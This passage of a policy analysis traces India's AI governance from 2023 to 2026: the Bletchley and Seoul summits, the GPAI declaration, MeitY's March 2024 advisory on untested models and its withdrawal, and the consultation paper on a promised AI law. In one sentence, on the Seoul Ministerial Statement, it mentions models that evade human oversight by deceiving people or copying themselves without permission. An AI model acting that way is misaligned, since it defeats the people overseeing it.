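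The Declaration covers the training stage, since the text published by the UK government calls for AI to be "designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely. India had therefore endorsed a principle for developers that its own laws didn't enforce.

This gap may not have seemed urgent in Delhi in 2023. As Mehra pointed out, the most fundamental AI development was happening elsewhere, so a frontier model was much more likely to come from California than from Bengaluru. But Indians could use foreign models and be harmed by their misuse, even though India had no say in how the developers had tested them.

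## What became of the position he set out?

The global framework that Chandrasekhar predicted in November 2023 did not arrive on time. The following March, his ministry told companies to get the government's permission before releasing untested AI models in India, but withdrew the demand two weeks later. He left office in June 2024, when Modi formed a new government without him after the general election. In 2026 the government came to accept the idea of an AI law, and Chandrasekhar called for clear laws too. But by early December the ministry had not published the consultation paper it had promised for early November.

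### The forecast of a global framework

On 3 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley summit ended, Chandrasekhar told reporters in Delhi that governments would "have the global framework in place" by the Korean summit about six months later, according to DT Next. The discussion would move forward at GPAI's December meeting in New Delhi.

The report of the briefing doesn't cover what the framework would contain. But in his meeting with the Dutch at Bletchley he had spoken of international guardrails for platforms, so he was evidently expecting more than the general statement of principles governments had just agreed to there.

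Modi also urged speed when he opened the GPAI summit on 12 December. Countries "should not waste even one moment" and had to complete the global framework within a set time limit, he said, according to the text of his speech from the Indian Prime Minister's Office. He asked delegates how much testing an AI tool should have before it goes on the market, and whether an audit system could sort tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities. He warned that terrorists might get hold of AI tools. These concerns were closer to the frontier risks in the Bletchley Declaration than Chandrasekhar's talk of user harm was.

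Little of this reached the text that ministers approved the next day. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they promised to "continue to work within our respective jurisdictions" on safe and trustworthy AI, using regulations, policies or standards "as appropriate", so each country would go on making its own rules. They were concerned about disinformation, unemployment and threats to human rights, among other things, but didn't mention frontier models or tests before release. They were more specific about sharing computing power and datasets, and they made sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI's projects.

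Chandrasekhar presented the result as a success. He said that the 29 members had unanimously adopted the declaration and that it promised to put GPAI "at the front and centre" of shaping AI's future. Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), a news agency report, goes further and describes the members as pledging to create a global governance framework. The nearest passage in the declaration only supports developing "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms" collaboratively. According to the same report, GPAI still had to set broad principles and guardrails, which it would do over the next few months.

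GPAI did not become the centre of AI governance that he described. During India's year as lead chair, GPAI's members announced an integrated partnership with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, according to a later declaration from Belgrade (GPAI, 2024). GPAI kept its name, and its council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit (GPAI, 2026).

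The Korean summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three texts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them in full. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the first two, the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety. The same ten countries had backed the testing statement at Bletchley, and India was again not among them. India joined 26 other countries and the EU in backing the third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, is not listed as backing any of the three.

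The Ministerial Statement goes well beyond what India had agreed to at Bletchley. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. By joining, India took a position on the dangers that Chandrasekhar's social media argument had left out. The ministers planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

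However, none of the three texts is a global framework in his sense. The ministers wrote of establishing frameworks "in our respective jurisdictions", and the leaders wanted different countries' frameworks to be interoperable, which assumes there will be several. The texts set no common rules for platforms and created no enforcement body. The ministers also recognised a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries, but that did little for India, whose people mostly used models from abroad.

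Chandrasekhar's forecast was wrong, although the cooperation he wanted did continue. He had predicted that a framework would be "in place" by the Seoul summit. The Ministerial Statement could be read as the start of one, since the thresholds could have become common limits, but they were still only a plan.

The Seoul summit did give India a possible next step. The leaders' texts backed a network of AI safety institutes, mostly public bodies that test models and advise governments. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) saw India's part in the Ministerial Statement as a sign of political appetite for its own institute. They argued that an institute would keep India involved in international safety work, and that stronger national testing capacity could help counteract burdensome regulation.

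### The advisory of March 2024

While the international talks continued, MeitY briefly went much further at home. In late February 2024, a user on X posted the answer that Google's chatbot Gemini gave when asked whether Modi was a fascist. Gemini had said that Modi was accused of bringing in policies that some experts described as "fascist", but it was more guarded about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Chandrasekhar responded that the answer directly violated the IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code, according to Scroll.in's *Only 'large platforms' need Centre's permission to deploy certain AI products* (2024). It was legally uncertain whether rules for platforms that host other people's content applied to text generated by a chatbot.

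About a week later, on 1 March, the ministry issued an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), to all online intermediaries and platforms. They could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the government's "explicit permission". They also had to label the output as possibly unreliable, and the ministry suggested using a pop-up to inform users. Other clauses covered bias, deepfakes and threats to elections. Platforms had to comply immediately and report to the ministry within 15 days. The ministry warned of prosecution for breaches of the underlying Act and rules. It did not explain how companies should apply for permission or how it would decide whether to grant it.

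The announcement alarmed many Indian start-ups and investors. According to The Decoder, some feared that slow approvals would make them less competitive, and a claim spread on X that even small open-source language models would need approval. One complaint was that only giant corporations could afford the extra testing.

Chandrasekhar replied on 4 March that the permission requirement applied only to large platforms, not to start-ups. He described permission, labelling and user consent as an "insurance policy" for platforms, which consumers could otherwise sue. In a second post that day, he argued that companies putting "lab level" AI on the public internet could protect themselves from liability by asking permission first, and blamed the confusion on people who should know better. Vaishnaw also played down the advisory, saying that it was not a "regulatory framework", that it applied to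 social media platforms, and that its message was to "test your model before launching", according to The Wire (2024).

These explanations did not match the text, which was addressed to every intermediary and platform and did not exempt start-ups. In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, Sinha (2024) objected more fundamentally that the ministry had not cited any law allowing it to demand prior approval, and that an advisory has no statutory force. The terms "undertested" and "unreliable" had no legal or settled scientific definition, which made meaningful compliance almost impossible. Sinha also asked what power the government had to protect a platform that broke the law, and why start-ups couldn't have permission too if it really was a form of insurance.

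The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), compared the two versions and presumed that industry concerns had prompted the change.

| Provision | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for untested or unreliable models | Included | Dropped |
| Report to MeitY within 15 days | Included | Dropped |
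| Warning that a model's output may be unreliable | Included | Kept |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Included | Kept |
| Labels or metadata on possible deepfakes | Included | Kept |
| Laws that users' AI content must not break | IT Act and IT Rules | Extended to all other laws in force |

The new version still did not exempt start-ups, despite what both ministers had said. AZB & Partners considered it non-binding and noted that Vaishnaw had told the press the advisory was not binding. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. The government did correct the mistake quickly, but consulting beforehand would probably have exposed the same problems.

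It isn't clear who wanted the permission rule. One official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that it resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. This would fit the ministry's usual preference for light regulation. But the official was anonymous, the published account does not name the agency, and by then MeitY had good reason to distance itself from an unpopular document. AZB & Partners, citing media reports, traced the advisory to the ministry's internal discussions about the Digital India Act. The timing also points to the Gemini dispute, though MeitY's stated reason was that platforms were neglecting their existing duties. Several of these explanations could be true. Whatever its origin, a MeitY official signed the advisory and Chandrasekhar defended it in public.

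The advisory did not fit Chandrasekhar's position well. It was the closest India had come to checking AI before release, so it addressed the complaint that rules based on harm arrive too late. But whether a model needed permission depended on its reliability rather than its danger. A thoroughly tested model that gave accurate instructions for making a pathogen might not have needed permission, although the clauses on unlawful content could still have applied. Four months earlier, Chandrasekhar had also warned against regulating technology "out of existence", and the start-ups now accused his ministry of doing roughly that.

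### From guidelines to a promised law

In early 2024 the government still expected the Digital India Act to deal with AI, and AZB & Partners thought it would probably go out for consultation that July. Mohanty and Sahu still called it a proposal in November, five months after Chandrasekhar left office.

The government began with guidelines, releasing its India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, with principles such as trust and putting people first. They list deepfakes, misinformation and algorithmic bias among the main risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), and recommend reviewing existing laws for gaps, including on liability and the misuse of generative AI. They also propose an AI safety institute, a governance group and an expert committee. The recommended review was a more cautious version of Chandrasekhar's position in December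 2023, when he cited the existing laws in Parliament without discussing whether they had gaps. In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage.

That position lasted about six months. Vaishnaw said in June 2026 that India needed a law, and on 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, explained that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the government's first concerns about AI, but that the threats were changing. "We may need to make a new law," he said, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). Krishnan didn't regard this as a reversal. He said that he and Vaishnaw had always intended to consider regulation when the time was right, as they had stated before, and that now "the time is getting right". His account is consistent with the December 2025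 statement, which left room for a later law, but less consistent with Vaishnaw's flat denial in April 2023 that the government was considering one.

On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He meant a mixture of law and technology, because he thought legislation alone could not govern AI. He expected industry to take the main responsibility for managing the risks. Safety was to be the most important subject. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) also lists skills, inclusivity and restricting harm among the themes.

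The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported that the paper would cover "user harm", the phrase Chandrasekhar had used throughout 2023. The emphasis on deepfakes was also familiar from his speeches. This shows some continuity in the ministry's thinking about AI, but it is weak evidence of his personal influence, since the phrase is common and deepfakes had become a much bigger problem.

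Later that month Vaishnaw said consultations on AI legislation would begin in the coming weeks, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). No consultation paper had appeared when the original deadline passed in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on recent progress in AI.

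The ministry's reason is understandable, because a paper written around last summer's models could be out of date before anyone had time to respond. But AI will probably still be changing quickly when the next draft is ready, so the same reason could justify delay indefinitely. Chandrasekhar had warned at Bletchley about letting innovation get ahead of regulation, yet the ministry was now delaying regulation because innovation was moving so fast. It could have published a draft and asked for comments on the newest models, since a consultation paper is easier to revise than a law.

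### Chandrasekhar's article of September 2026

Three weeks before Vaishnaw promised the paper, the Malayalam newspaper Metro Vaartha published an article by Chandrasekhar, *എഐയ്ക്കൊപ്പം വളരണം, സൈബർ സുരക്ഷയും*, whose title means roughly that cybersecurity must grow along with AI. He argued that voluntary standards are not enough to prevent the misuse of AI. He wanted clear laws, accountable systems and procedures to make sure companies meet safety standards.

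Much of this was consistent with what he had said in 2023. He wrote that the question was whether laws and safeguards were growing with AI, not whether to stop its growth. That is close to what he had said earlier about innovation and regulation, and he had never proposed leaving platforms to regulate themselves. Disinformation was still his main example, but he now described how one person could use AI to write false stories, turn them into videos and spread them through many accounts, work that once needed far more people.

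Citing a recent Anthropic report on the misuse of AI, he now listed a wider range of dangers, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and the misuse of biological research alongside disinformation. His earlier comparison with social media was a poor guide to risks such as biological misuse. He also noted that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run leading AI companies, had expressed concern about the technology. He cited these industry warnings as a reason to act, although in December 2023 he had accused the Bletchley summit of "demonising AI".

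His call for compliance procedures was the biggest practical change. In 2023 he had mostly talked about accountability for harm to users, whereas a company's compliance with safety standards can be checked before anyone is hurt. The government could require such checks through a single AI law or add them to its existing rules for platforms.

There is no evidence that the article influenced the government. Vaishnaw had said three months before the article appeared that India needed a law, and Krishnan had said in July that discussions were under way.
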